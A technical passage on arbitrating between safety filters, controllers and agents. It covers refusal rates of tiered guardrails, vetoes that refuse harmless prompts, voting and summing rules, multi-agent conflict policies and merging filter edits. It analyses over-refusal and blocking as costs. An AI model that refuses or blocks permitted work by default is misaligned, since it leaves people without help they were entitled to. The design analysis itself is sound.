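The original tiered system refused far fewer harmless prompts than the simple one. Adjusting the simple system's single threshold reduced these refusals just as much and let fewer harmful prompts through than the original tiered system did. The adjusted tiered system did slightly better, but that advantage disappeared when the researchers chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest. Both systems then answered 2.8% of harmful prompts and refused 14.0% of harmless ones, and the best tiered settings no longer used the second check.

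In the original tiered system, the second check blocked 13 answers, seven to harmful prompts and six to harmless ones. One of the harmless prompts asked how best to choke an opponent in judo. Jev scored the question 0.88 and the answer 0.80, so the second check repeated the first one's mistake. It also corrected some mistakes. For example, the simple system would have blocked "What is suicide?", which scored 0.59, but the answer scored only 0.03.

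The study used one small language model and counted a harmful prompt as answered even if the answer was safe. A researcher read 40 such answers from the unfiltered model and found that six were safe. The harmless prompts were also unusually difficult, so the refusal rates would probably be lower in ordinary use.

Under a veto rule, a system refuses at least as many legitimate outputs as its most restrictive filter does. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, Amazon's Bedrock guardrail scored 0.112 on one collection of harmless prompts, while most of the other guardrails scored above 0.9. Any veto system that included Bedrock would also refuse the harmless prompts that Bedrock refused.

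Extra filters also take time. The fastest filter in those tests took about 0.04 seconds on harmless prompts, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructed to reason step by step, took 7.88 seconds. If both ran in parallel on every output, each user would wait for the slower one. If the fast filter decided 92% of cases and passed the other 8% to the slow one, the average wait would be about 0.67 seconds. Those models are old and the times will have changed, but the same calculation applies to any pair of fast and slow filters.

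### When a refusal does harm

A veto rule is safe only if blocking the output is safe. Suppose a pharmacy assistant has one rule that requires it to warn customers about dangerous combinations of medicines, and another that forbids it to mention a person's prescriptions on a shared family account. A customer using a shared account asks about new tablets that are dangerous to take with her heart medicine. A full answer breaks the privacy rule, while an answer without the warning breaks the safety rule. Giving no answer also breaks the safety rule if she already has the tablets at home. Under a veto rule she would get no answer, which may be the most dangerous of the three outcomes.

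A general warning to check with a pharmacist before taking the tablets with any other medicine might satisfy both rules. If the safety rule requires the assistant to name the heart medicine, no output can satisfy both, and the rules' owners have to decide beforehand which one takes priority. A designer can find such cases by treating "no reply" as another proposed output and checking it against every component's contract.

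Tool calls have a similar problem. Suppose an agent changes a database password and then tries to update the programs that use it. If a hook that protects those programs' settings denies the second call, the programs lose access to the database. Denying both calls or allowing both would have been better. Claude Code's order of deny, defer, ask and allow ranks answers by how much they restrict the agent, but the most restrictive answer doesn't always prevent the most harm.

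### Rules that change other rules

Many policies contain exceptions. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that advises on using a named person's social-media posts. A basic rule requires the chatbot to explain that this isn't legal advice. If the user is under pressure from a deadline, an exception removes that duty, but the chatbot must then tell the user to stop collecting data until a lawyer approves. If a separate filter enforced each rule and any filter could veto a reply, the filter for the basic rule would still refuse replies that the exception allows. The arbiter therefore has to apply the exceptions before it counts refusals.

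Zhang and colleagues tested whether models can do this. They wrote three policies for each of 1,000 conversations. The first contained independent rules, the second added exceptions and conditions, and the third expressed similar rules in invented terms that no model could have learned in training. A model succeeded only if it listed exactly the rules that the conversation broke. The table compares OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, a model built to check text against a policy.

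| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| Safeguard, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Safeguard, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

This test is demanding because the policies with exceptions contain about 29 rules on average. A model that judged each rule correctly 96.5% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole list right only about 36% of the time. A filter that only permits or refuses doesn't need to get every rule right, since one genuine violation is enough for a refusal. The test's labels are also uncertain because they came from a majority vote of three language models, which may share mistakes. However, human experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels they reviewed.

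When rules had exceptions and conditions, the exceptions were the most common source of error for most models. Models often applied an exception because a phrase in the conversation resembled its condition, even though the rest of the conversation showed that the exception didn't apply. This error can remove a valid refusal and let a harmful output through.

Safeguard's score on those policies rose from 2.0% to 42.3% when it judged one rule at a time. Part of the gain came from receiving the relevant parts of the policy already organised. A developer can get some of the same benefit by recording which exceptions affect which rules and having ordinary code collect them before each check. Checking each rule separately takes about 29 model calls per conversation for an average policy of this kind, instead of one.

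## Choosing between competing actions

When components propose different actions for a machine that is already moving, the arbiter has to select an action rather than block the output. If one part of a car proposes braking and another proposes keeping the current speed, the car will do something in the next second even if the arbiter blocks both proposals.

Suppose three components each score three actions, giving better actions higher scores. Component A monitors a pedestrian ahead, B monitors a lorry close behind, and C is designed to keep the trip on time.

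| Component | Brake | Keep speed | Swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (pedestrian) | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| B (lorry) | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| C (journey time) | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Sum | 10 | 16 | 19 |

Three common rules select three different actions. If A has priority, the car brakes. If each component votes for the action it scores highest, the car keeps its speed by two votes to one. If the arbiter adds the scores, the car swerves.

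Suppose B's developer had used a scale from 0 to 30, tripling all of B's scores. The sums become 10 for braking, 36 for keeping speed and 33 for swerving, so the car keeps its speed. Nothing on the road has changed, and B still ranks the actions in the same order. Any scale more than twice the original would have had this effect.

### Fixed priority

A fixed priority needs only a ranking of the components and one proposal from each. It is fast and predictable, and engineers can easily check which component's proposal was used. But it ignores how much the other components' scores differ between the actions. If A scored braking at 7.1 and swerving at 7, the car would still brake in front of the lorry because of that 0.1 difference.

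The right ranking can also change with the situation. *Synthesis-Based Resolution of Feature Interactions in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gafford, Dürschmid and colleagues, 2020) describes a drone with one controller that keeps it inside a permitted area and another that keeps it away from a pursuing drone. If the second controller always has priority, the drone may leave the permitted area to escape. If the first always has priority, the pursuer may catch it. A fixed ranking works best where one requirement outweighs the others in every situation, not just most.

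Ranking the components also means revising the ranking whenever somebody adds a component. In *Variable-Specific Resolutions for Feature Interactions*, Bocovich and Atlee (2014) instead rank kinds of action, such as the driver's own commands, safety actions and conveniences. A new safety feature then takes the rank already given to safety actions.

### A safe default for each variable

Bocovich and Atlee's main idea is to write one rule for each variable that several components set, whichever components those happen to be. They examined 24 car features, which make 276 pairs, and found only six such variables. They therefore needed six rules. Four of them show how much the appropriate rule depends on the variable:

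- For acceleration, the driver's commands come first, then safety features, then the rest. Within each category, the lowest value applies.
- For steering, the driver also comes first. If only automatic features are steering, the car uses their average.
- For brake pressure, safety features come first. The car uses the highest pressure they propose, or the average if the car is swaying and several of them are trying to steady it.
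- For a warning light that one feature turns on and another turns off, the car does both in turn. The light blinks, which alerts the driver to the conflict.

Suppose cruise control proposes an acceleration of 1 m/s², the speed limiter proposes −0.5, and the feature that keeps a distance from obstacles proposes −2. The last two are safety features, so the car slows at 2 m/s². If the driver presses the accelerator and requests 1.5, the car speeds up, even with an obstacle ahead. The lowest value therefore wins only within a category. A designer who wants obstacle braking to override the accelerator pedal has to rank the categories differently.

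These rules work only if one direction is reliably safer. Lower acceleration is usually safer, but Gafford and colleagues point out that speeding up may be safer when another vehicle is too close behind. The lorry in the example is such a case. Many other variables have no safer direction. A room can be too hot or too cold, and a refund can be too large or too small.

A separate rule for each variable can also produce a bad combination. Hard braking may be the safe choice for speed and a sharp turn the safe choice for direction, but a car that does both may skid. Bocovich and Atlee prove that their outputs are conflict-free, meaning that no two commands set the same variable to different values, but the proof doesn't cover indirect conflicts like this one. *Continuous Variable-Specific Resolutions of Feature Interactions* extends the method to variables that affect each other and tries to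 make the output change smoothly over time. It tests three rules on 15 features in a driving simulator.

The 2014 study was meant to find out whether a developer could express rules like its six in a particular formal language. Bocovich and Atlee didn't test whether the six rules were safe, and they say it didn't matter for their purpose whether the rules were the right ones. The small number of rules is the more useful result for somebody designing an arbiter.

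### Averaging

Averaging suits commands that can correct an error by a larger or smaller amount. If one stability feature steers right because the car has drifted left, and another steers slightly left because the car is starting to sway, a steering angle between the two may be better than either.

Averaging fails when the acceptable values have a gap between them. Suppose a car has an obstacle straight ahead, and one component steers 10 degrees left while another steers 10 degrees right. Either would miss the obstacle, but the average is zero, so the car drives into it. Adding a third component that also steers 10 degrees left gives an average of 3.3 degrees left, which may still hit the obstacle. The median of the three is 10 degrees left, which misses it. With an odd number of proposals, the median is always one that a component made.

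Averaging also gives more weight to a goal when more programs pursue it. If a team installs two similar lane-keeping programs, lane-keeping counts twice. And many actions can't be averaged, since no action lies halfway between deleting a file and keeping it.

Researchers have found a similar problem in modular reinforcement learning, which divides a task among several learners, called modules. Each module has its own reward, and an arbiter combines the modules' preferences into one action. *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Anand and colleagues, 2021) says that averaging the modules' preferred actions leads to oscillation, instability and worse results than the system could otherwise achieve.

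### Votes and sums

Voting needs only a shared list of actions and each component's top-scoring action, so it ignores how strong the preferences are. In the example, C's vote decides in favour of keeping speed, although C scores it only one point above swerving and it is the worst of the three actions for A's pedestrian.

Votes can also split between similar actions. Suppose the list contains "keep speed" and "keep speed and sound the horn", and B votes for one while C votes for the other. Both actions then tie with braking at one vote each, even though two of the three components still rank braking last.

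A sum takes the strength of preferences into account. Russell and Zimdars, in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave this rule its standard form for learned modules. Each module i reports a *Q-value*, Qᵢ(s, a), which is its estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. The arbiter selects the action with the highest sum,

Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a).

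This lets the arbiter choose compromises. No component in the example ranks swerving first, so an arbiter that receives only each component's first choice could never select it.

However, the modules have to estimate their values in the right way. In Q-learning, a common method, each module assumes that the system will take that module's preferred actions from then on. In a car, A might give a high value to keeping speed for one more second because it assumes it can brake afterwards, but the arbiter may not let it. Gupta and colleagues call this the illusion of control. Another method, Sarsa, learns from the actions the whole system actually takes. Russell and Zimdars found that the combined system reaches the best overall policy if every module uses Sarsa, but falls short of it with Q-learning.

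Even with Sarsa, the modules' rewards must be on comparable scales. A team that writes all the modules can arrange that, but if they come from different developers, nobody may know whether 10 points from one module matters as much as 10 from another.

### Five conditions that no rule can meet

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. In 2006, Bhat, Isbell and Mateas applied his theorem to modular reinforcement learning, treating an agent as a society whose modules choose its next action. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, list the conditions:

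- *Universality*: the rule can handle any set of modules.
- *Unanimity*: if every module ranks an action first, the agent takes it.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the choice between two actions doesn't depend on whether a third is available.
- *Scale invariance*: multiplying all of one module's values by the same positive number doesn't change the choice.
- *Non-dictatorship*: no module gets its way every time.

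No rule satisfies all five conditions when there are three or more actions, but a simple majority does when there are only two. The table shows what each rule selects in the example and a condition it breaks.

| Rule | Choice | Condition broken |
|---|---|---|
| A has priority | Brake | Non-dictatorship |
| Vote for a favourite | Keep speed | Independence |
| Majority vote on each pair of actions | Keep speed | Universality |
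| Sum | Swerve | Scale invariance |
| Sum, after rescaling each component to run from 0 to 1 | Swerve | Independence |

Majority votes on pairs of actions work in the example, because keeping speed beats both of the other actions. But suppose A ranked the actions as brake, keep, swerve, while B ranked them keep, swerve, brake, and C ranked them swerve, brake, keep. Braking would beat keeping speed, keeping speed would beat swerving, and swerving would beat braking, each by two votes to one, so there would be no winner because no action would beat both of the others.

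Rescaling each component's scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1 corrects for mismatched scales, but it can make the choice between two actions depend on whether a third, losing action is available. With all three actions available, the rescaled sums are 1 for braking, 2 for keeping speed and 2.23 for swerving, whatever scale B's developer used, so swerving wins. If the brakes fail, the arbiter removes braking from the list and rescales the remaining scores. A then gives 0 to keeping speed and 1 to swerving, and B and C do the opposite, so keeping speed wins by 2 to 1.

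Multiplying the scores instead of adding them also removes the effect of tripling B's scale, since every product triples. The products are 0, 0 and 245, so the car swerves. But the result depends on where each component's scale has its zero. If B's developer subtracted 10 from all of B's scores, they would be −10, 0 and −3. The gaps between the scores and the choice under a plain sum would not change, but swerving would have the lowest product, −105. A learned module's rewards often have no natural unit or zero.

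The theorem implies that any rule must break one of the conditions for some set of modules. A particular system may never contain that set, so its arbiter won't necessarily go wrong. A designer can therefore choose which condition to give up.

One option is to give up universality by restricting how the components may rank the actions. Suppose several controllers propose speeds for a car, and each rates a speed lower the further it is from its own proposal. With an odd number of controllers, the median proposal wins a majority vote against any other speed, so cycles can't occur. Steering around an obstacle doesn't meet this requirement, because left and right are both good and straight ahead is bad.

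Another option is to make the values comparable by having every component express its scores in the same unit, such as expected injuries. Tripling one component's scores would then be an error rather than a matter of taste. But somebody has to adapt every component that uses different units and decide how many minutes of delay are worth a small risk of injury. A component's developer probably can't make that decision alone.

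### An arbiter with its own goal

Bhat, Isbell and Mateas recommended giving up non-dictatorship by adding a "benevolent dictator", a module that decides which of the others to follow. They didn't specify how it should decide. Simpkins and Isbell proposed Arbi-Q, an arbiter that learns this from its own reward. In each situation, it selects a module, and the agent takes that module's top-ranked action. Only the top-ranked actions matter, so changing the scale of a module's rewards has no effect.

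Simpkins and Isbell tested Arbi-Q on a simulated rabbit in a grid of 25 squares, with one module learning to find food and another learning to avoid a wolf. The arbiter receives 1 point when the rabbit eats, 0.5 for a step in which it avoids the wolf without eating, and 0 when it is caught. When the two modules' rewards were on the same scale, Arbi-Q scored about as well as a method that adds the modules' Sarsa values. Simpkins and Isbell then multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, as might happen if somebody installed a module from another project. The summing method settled at a lower score, while Arbi-Q's score didn't fall.

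This small test used two modules and gave Arbi-Q one advantage, because the arbiter's reward was the same score that the researchers used to compare the methods, and the sum never received it. The result still supports the narrower claim that a sum is sensitive to scale and Arbi-Q isn't.

The arbiter can also lose some of the benefit of dividing the task. Each module tracks the rabbit and one other thing, so it has only 625 situations to learn. An arbiter that considers the rabbit, food and wolf together has 15,625. With two modules to choose from, it has to learn 31,250 values, half the 62,500 for a single learner that chooses directly among four movements.

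A more basic limitation is that an arbiter of this kind can't compromise. Gupta and colleagues object that it gives one module complete control at each moment. In the driving example, it could follow A and brake, or follow B or C and keep speed, but not swerve. Their system, GRACIAS, multiplies each module's values by a weight between 0 and 1, which can change with the situation, and adds the results. It learns the weights from the reward for the whole task. If B's scores were three times too high, a weight of one-third for B and 1 for the others would restore the original choice. They report that GRACIAS did significantly better than earlier methods on the rabbit problem, a racing problem and the video game Qbert, and that it was highly robust to mismatched scales.

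Both systems shift the difficulty to defining a reward for the whole task. This is easy for a game, which already has a score. For a car or a customer-service assistant, designers must decide how to weigh delay against injury, a judgement they could avoid when the modules were separate. A learned arbiter is also harder to inspect than a list of priorities, so it probably makes most sense where the system can safely make many mistakes during training.

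### Building an action that nobody proposed

Sometimes all the proposals are bad. If the drone moves directly away from the boundary, it gets closer to the pursuer, and if it moves directly away from the pursuer, it crosses the boundary. Flying along the boundary might avoid both problems, but neither controller proposes it.

Gafford and colleagues generate many possible velocities and use a model of the drone and its surroundings to predict the effect of each over the next second. For example, sampling three directions from −1 to 1, with ten samples per unit, gives 8,000 candidates. The system scores each candidate by how far it meets or misses each requirement, converts the scores to a common range, and picks the candidate with the highest weighted total. Unlike the requirement weakening described earlier, this method leaves the requirements unchanged.

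The researchers compared this method with a fixed priority and with a simpler method that scores only the actions the controllers have proposed. They tested each method on a simulated drone from the same 500 random starting conditions, for 1,500 flights in total. Besides the boundary and pursuer controllers, the drone had one that enforced a minimum height in certain regions and one that stopped it from hitting the ground.

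Building new actions scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher overall than using a fixed priority. The improvement was larger for the boundary (0.74) and the pursuer (0.57). The minimum height did not differ significantly, and the ground controller's score was 0.43 standard deviations worse, mainly because the new method used some spare height to avoid violations elsewhere. The comparison slightly favours the new method because only the new method directly maximises the overall score.

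Building new actions improved the overall score compared with only scoring existing proposals, but the improvement was too small to be statistically significant. It appeared only during conflicts. These lowered the total score by about 1.47 on average when the system only scored existing proposals, and building new actions reduced that loss by 0.29, or about a fifth. Much of the advantage over a fixed priority therefore seems to come from checking each proposal against every requirement, which is simpler to add to an existing arbiter than building new actions.

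The method depends on a prediction, so it can select a bad action if the pursuer doesn't behave as predicted. The weighted total can also hide a serious failure. In one calculation by Gafford and colleagues, the selected velocity scores 1 for the boundary and −0.92 for the pursuer, where a negative score means that the drone breaks the requirement. The weighted total is still positive, at 0.04. An arbiter that adds scores should therefore also record them separately, and a designer may want to rule out any action that falls below a minimum on one of them.

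### Several agents in one space

When several agents share a space, the arbiter decides which of their next actions can happen together. *Communication-Efficient Digital-Twin Coordination for Heterogeneous LLM Embodied Agents over Computing Power Networks* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that does this for simulated robot arms, each controlled by a language model. Each arm sends the server its intended action and any limits the action places on shared objects. The server uses fixed rules to work out which actions are compatible and tells the other arms to stop. In a sorting task, this needed less than a seventieth of the communication that conversation between the agents required, with a similar success rate. The arms begin to act while they report, so an order to stop may reach an arm that is already moving.

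Stopping every agent involved in a conflict seems safe and treats them all equally. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments*, measured what it costs. In their simulated world, all the agents choose from the same frozen picture of a grid, and the arbiter then settles their requests. An agent can move one square at a time. It can enter an occupied square only if the occupant is also moving out, and two agents can't swap places. Chen and colleagues compared five policies:

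- *Joint rejection* refuses every agent that requests a contested square.
- *Sequential* handles requests one at a time in the order they arrive, and updates the grid after each.
- *Fixed ID* gives a contested square to the agent with the highest permanent rank.
- *Random tickets* gives it to the agent with the best randomly drawn number.
- *Rotating slots* gives it to the agent whose turn it is to rank highest.

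The test for order dependence used eight situations with six agents each. Requests were submitted in all 720 possible orders under every policy, for a total of 28,800 trials. Within each situation, every policy except the sequential one put the agents in the same final positions regardless of order, as long as the tickets and turns stayed the same. The sequential policy produced up to six different results. In one situation, each agent in a line tried to move into the square ahead. If the arbiter handles the leader first, everyone can move, but if it handles the last agent first, the square ahead of that agent is still occupied.

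No policy put two agents in one square or broke the other movement rules, so order dependence didn't make the sequential policy unsafe. It does make the results harder to reproduce, because a slow network connection could change which agent gets through.

Chen and colleagues then ran 2,160 longer episodes of up to 24 steps, using three tasks, three group sizes and two mirror-image layouts. In the doorway task, agents had to pass through a narrow gap. In the chain task, they moved in a line, and in the hub task, they visited a shared square and returned home. The first three columns show results for the original layout with the largest group. The last column shows results from a separate test, described below.

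| Policy | Doorway: agents finished | Chain: average steps | Hub: agents finished | Moves allowed, out of a possible 495 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint rejection | 31.25% | 3.17 | 0% | 465 |
| Sequential | 89.58% | 5.21 | 100% | 451 |
| Fixed ID | 91.67% | 3.17 | 100% | 487 |
| Random tickets | 90.28% | 3.17 | 100% | 488 |
| Rotating slots | 88.89% | 3.17 | 100% | 487 |

Joint rejection removes order dependence but leaves most agents stuck. If two agents request the doorway and the arbiter refuses both, they are likely to request it again at the next step, with the same result. At the doorway, 69% of agents were refused at least eight times in a row under joint rejection, compared with 4% to 8% under the other policies. The share of agents that reached their goals was 59 percentage points higher with random tickets than with joint rejection (95% confidence interval 50 to 68), and 64 points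 higher in the mirror-image layout.

The choice among the other four policies matters much less. Fixed ID did slightly better than random tickets at the doorway, but it always favours the same agents. Random tickets give every agent an equal chance in each draw, although some agents still waited a long time. Even with these policies, all six agents reached their goals in only 50% to 62.5% of doorway episodes.

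The last column compares the policies with the best possible result for a single step. Chen and colleagues generated 120 random situations and tried every combination of the requested moves in each to find the largest number that could happen together, which came to 495 across all the situations. Random tickets allowed 488. The policy can miss a move because it picks a winner for each square before checking whether that agent's path is clear, and it doesn't go back to the losers if the winner is blocked. Joint rejection allowed 94% of the possible moves, more than the sequential policy, but it did far worse at the doorway. Counting the actions allowed at each step can therefore fail to show that the same few agents are refused every time.

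The same problem arises with objects that only a limited number of agents can use. When Chen and colleagues sent four users to an object with room for one, two or three, the older arbiter in their software admitted too many in all 72 cases. It had checked each request separately and found each one valid. Joint rejection prevented this but admitted nobody, while sequential handling filled every place without exceeding the limit.

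The researchers also checked whether a log was enough to reconstruct a run. Across 12 scripted runs, a separate program rebuilt the complete state of the world from the log, without calling a language model, and matched all 156 saved checkpoints. It also detected all 1,332 errors that the researchers had introduced, such as deleted, repeated or altered records. It caught every error only because they had kept the original final record somewhere else. Without that record, the program accepted all 144 logs that had been cut short, so anyone who relies on such a log should store its last entry where the agents can't change it. A correct replay shows only that the log is consistent, and the decisions in it may still have been poor.

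The audit's main weakness is that scripts controlled the agents in all the comparisons above. The scripts followed the shortest path and kept trying, whereas a language model might wait, take another route or give up. Chen and colleagues also examined 30 earlier runs with language models. Only 150 of the 5,379 proposals in those runs were moves, and no two agents validly requested the same square, so all five policies gave identical results. Later trials with live models were few, and several stopped early. The audit is good evidence that rejecting every contender can halt a system, but not of how often language-model agents compete in this way.

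### Asking a person

A person can weigh considerations that no component scores, but needs enough time and information. The robot between two objects, described in an earlier section, had at most 0.46 seconds, so asking a person would have been pointless. An AI shop assistant that can't decide whether to pay a refund can usually wait a few hours for a person's answer.

The designer has to choose what the system does while it waits for a person's answer and check that choice against every component's contract, as with the missing reply in the pharmacy example. The question should include each component's proposal and the likely result of following it, because "Component A and component B disagree. Continue?" makes it easy for people to just click yes. The answer should expire if the account or file changes before the system acts on it.

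People only have time to settle a limited number of conflicts. If an assistant handles 100,000 requests a day and one in 1,000 leads to a conflict, somebody has to answer 100 questions a day. At three minutes each, that takes five hours. If the same question keeps getting the same answer, the team can turn that answer into a rule, which leaves people more time for unfamiliar cases.

### Switching one component off

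Disabling a component ends its conflicts at once and needs no arbiter, but it also stops all its other work, including in situations where there was never a conflict.

In March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Volvo's automatic emergency braking worked when a person was driving, but it was off whenever Uber's system was in control. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, Uber gave two reasons for this. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no way to rank their commands if both tried to brake. This left the human operator as the backup, and she had been looking at her phone.

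After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on which system should have priority when both issued braking commands. These changes addressed both of the original conflicts, so Volvo's emergency braking could stay on during tests.

Leaving two braking systems on without arbitration isn't safe either. Bocovich and Atlee mention the 2010 Toyota Prius, in which badly coordinated braking features reduced drivers' ability to brake and led to crashes and injuries. A designer could instead give an emergency system partial control, letting it increase the braking but never reduce it. This amounts to the highest-pressure rule described above. The designer would then have to check how often the system brakes for no reason, since that is dangerous with a lorry close behind.

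Before switching off a component, a team can run that component's contribution tests, described in the section on testing, on the system without it. If a test fails, the remaining components don't do what the component did in that test. For example, if a car fails the test in which a pedestrian crosses in front of it, the team needs a replacement for the component before the car goes back on the road.

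## Merging edits to the same text

The arbiters described so far permit an output, refuse it or select an action. When filters rewrite a reply, the arbiter can often keep parts of several proposals, but it has to combine them into one text that still makes sense.

Three properties help to show whether this is possible. Let F(x) and G(x) be the texts that two filters produce from a text x.

- Two edits *commute* if either order gives the same text, so F(G(x)) = G(F(x)). The blog plugins in the first section don't commute.
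- An edit is *stable* if applying it twice changes nothing more, so F(F(x)) = F(x). A filter that adds a legal notice to every reply isn't stable, because a second run adds a second notice. It becomes stable if it first checks whether the notice is already there.
- A final text x satisfies every filter only if none of them would change it again, so F(x) = x and G(x) = x.

If two filters' edits are stable and commute on every text, running each filter once produces a text that neither will change again. Suppose filters F and G turn a text x into y = F(G(x)). Because F is stable, F(y) = F(F(G(x))) = F(G(x)) = y, so F doesn't change y. Because the edits commute, y is also G(F(x)), so G doesn't change it either, by the same argument. This extends to any number of stable filters if every pair commutes. For ten filters, a developer could check ten edits for stability and 45 pairs for commuting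 instead of trying every order.

No set of tests can establish that a property holds "on every text". Web developers have the same problem with *sanitizers*, programs that remove dangerous code from text submitted to a website. In *Fast and Precise Sanitizer Analysis with BEK*, Hooimeijer, Livshits and colleagues warn that applying two sanitizers can be safe in one order and dangerous in the other. They also report that a security filter in Internet Explorer turned some pages without JavaScript into pages with working JavaScript, which allowed attacks. They designed a language, BEK, for writing sanitizers that a program can analyse. A related paper, *BEK*, presents algorithms that check whether such edits are stable and commute. The method suits fixed text rules, but a language model used as a filter can't be written out this way.

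### A privacy filter and a lowercase filter

Guardrails AI makes a library of filters for language-model output, which it calls validators. In an example from Guardrails AI's *Handling Fix Results for Streaming in Guardrails*, a model writes "JOE is FUNNY and LIVES in NEW york". A privacy filter replaces names and places with placeholders, and another filter puts the text in lower case. The result depends on how the system combines them:

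| Method | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Privacy filter first | `<person> is funny and lives in <location>` |
| Lowercase filter first | `joe is funny and lives in new york` |
| Merge | `<PERSON> is funny and lives in <LOCATION>` |

*Handling fix results for streaming* (Chen, 2024) shows the first result with a similar sentence. The lowercase placeholders hide the same information, but a later program that looks for `<PERSON>` won't find them. The second result is worse because the text still reveals Joe's name and city. It can occur if the lowercase filter runs first and the privacy filter relies on capital letters to recognise names. Neither filter would then change the text again, so it passes the third check. A safer system would run the privacy filter on the original draft, keep a list of what it found, and search the final text for those words regardless of capitals.

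Guardrails AI merges its validators' edits when it *streams* a reply (sends it to the user while the model is still writing). Chen (2024) explains in *How we rewrote LLM Streaming to deal with validation failures* that the older version ran every validator on all the text so far each time a new chunk arrived. For a reply of 100 equal chunks, each validator would have processed 5,050 chunks' worth of text. In the newer version, each validator waits until it has the amount of text it needs. A privacy filter may need one sentence, while a politeness filter may need more to recognise sarcasm.

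In this design, validators can't run in sequence because each collects its own text and doesn't receive the others' changes. Instead, the system waits until every validator has collected enough text and produced its version, then merges the versions. A validator that needs the whole reply would presumably delay all output until the model had finished.

A *three-way merge* compares two edited versions with the original they share. Programmers use it to combine separately edited copies of code. If only one version changed a passage, the merge uses that change. If both changed it differently, another rule has to determine the result.

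| Original | Privacy filter | Lowercase filter | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| JOE | `<PERSON>` | joe | `<PERSON>` |
| FUNNY | FUNNY | funny | funny |
| LIVES | LIVES | lives | lives |
| NEW york | `<LOCATION>` | new york | `<LOCATION>` |

(The documentation prints "lives" in the privacy filter's version too, apparently by mistake, but the merged text would be the same.)

Only the two middle rows are simple. Both filters changed "JOE" and "NEW", and Guardrails AI doesn't explain why its merge keeps the placeholders there. Chen warns that the merge can mangle the output, mostly when the replaced passages overlap, but doesn't report how often this happens. The documentation contains a similar warning.

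Guardrails AI adapted its merge from Spyder Project's *three-merge*, which works character by character, whereas most tools for merging code work line by line. Merging in smaller units can keep more changes, but it can also combine changes that should stay separate. Suppose a draft gives a delivery time of 15 days. One filter corrects this to 10 by changing only the second digit, while another, using a different database, corrects it to 25 by changing only the first. A character-by-character merge could combine these edits into 20 days, a figure that neither filter proposed. A merge that treated each number as a unit would detect a conflict.

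The merged sentence about Joe also fails the third check, because the lowercase filter would still change `<PERSON>` to `<person>`. This is a fault in the filter's specification, which can be fixed by exempting placeholders from the lowercase rule. Running the privacy filter first would then produce the same text without a merge.

### The same filters in different modes

Outside streaming, Guardrails AI can either run validators one after another, applying their changes in the order the developer listed the validators, or run them at the same time and merge their changes. The two filters in the example could therefore produce `<person>` in one mode and `<PERSON>` in the other. The mode can depend on a process-count setting and on whether the surrounding program is already using Python's event loop, which runs tasks concurrently. Developers should therefore test the filters together in the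 same mode as the live system.

In concurrent mode, a validator can also raise an error, remove the text or ask the model for a new version. Errors take effect first, then removals, then requests for a new version. The system merges ordinary edits only if none of these applies. If two validators call for different kinds of removal, the system uses the kind chosen by the one that finishes first, so the result can depend on timing.

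NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* recommends running filters in sequence when they change a user's input, because parallel changes can produce errors that depend on timing. A fixed sequence combines the changes the same way each time, provided the filters give consistent results, but it can still be the wrong sequence, as in the lowercase example.

### Overlapping personal data

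Presidio, Microsoft's tool for hiding personal data, avoids some of these problems by separating detection from rewriting. Detectors mark passages, or *spans*, in the original text, and give each one a type and a confidence score. A separate program then makes all the replacements, so no detector has to read text that another has changed. The spans can still overlap, and Microsoft's *Presidio Anonymizer* sets out three rules for this:

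| Overlap | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Two detectors mark the same characters | The higher score wins, and ties are arbitrary | A number scored 0.7 as a phone number and 0.6 as a social security number becomes `<PHONE_NUMBER>` |
| One span contains the other | The longer span wins, even with a lower score | "Inigo Montoya", marked as a name, wins over "Inigo", marked as a first name |
| The spans partly overlap | Presidio replaces both | "George Washington Square Park" becomes `<PERSON><LOCATION>` |

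The first rule discards the alternative label. That does little harm if the system hides both types completely, but Presidio lets the operator choose a different treatment for each type, including masking only some characters. One of Microsoft's examples masks the last four digits of a phone number, which turns 034453334 into `03445****`. If that number were really a social security number that the operator wanted to remove completely, a slightly higher score for "phone number" would leave five digits visible.

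According to the code in Microsoft's *Presidio Anonymizer API Reference*, when two types have the same span and score, the one later in the list survives. The order in which the detectors' results arrive could therefore change how much the reader sees. An operator can avoid this by ranking the treatments so that complete removal always takes priority over partial masking.

The longer-span rule usually hides more text, but it can discard a more confident or more specific finding. It can also reveal a name that the operator meant to remove. For example, an operator might remove people's names but keep the names of organisations. In "Inigo Montoya Fencing School", the organisation's span contains the person's name, so Presidio drops the shorter span and leaves the person's name visible. The designer has to decide whether that is acceptable for a business named after a customer.

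When two detected spans partly overlap, replacing both hides everything that either detector found. However, one item can then look like two: the name of a park can become `<PERSON><LOCATION>`, and a single number can become `<PHONE_NUMBER><SSN>`. Presidio can optionally trim the lower-scoring span so that the two no longer overlap, but the park would still become `<PERSON><LOCATION>`.

Presidio joins spans of the same type into one if they overlap or if only spaces separate them. A list such as "Anna Ben Carla" could therefore become a single `<PERSON>`, which hides the names but loses the number of people.

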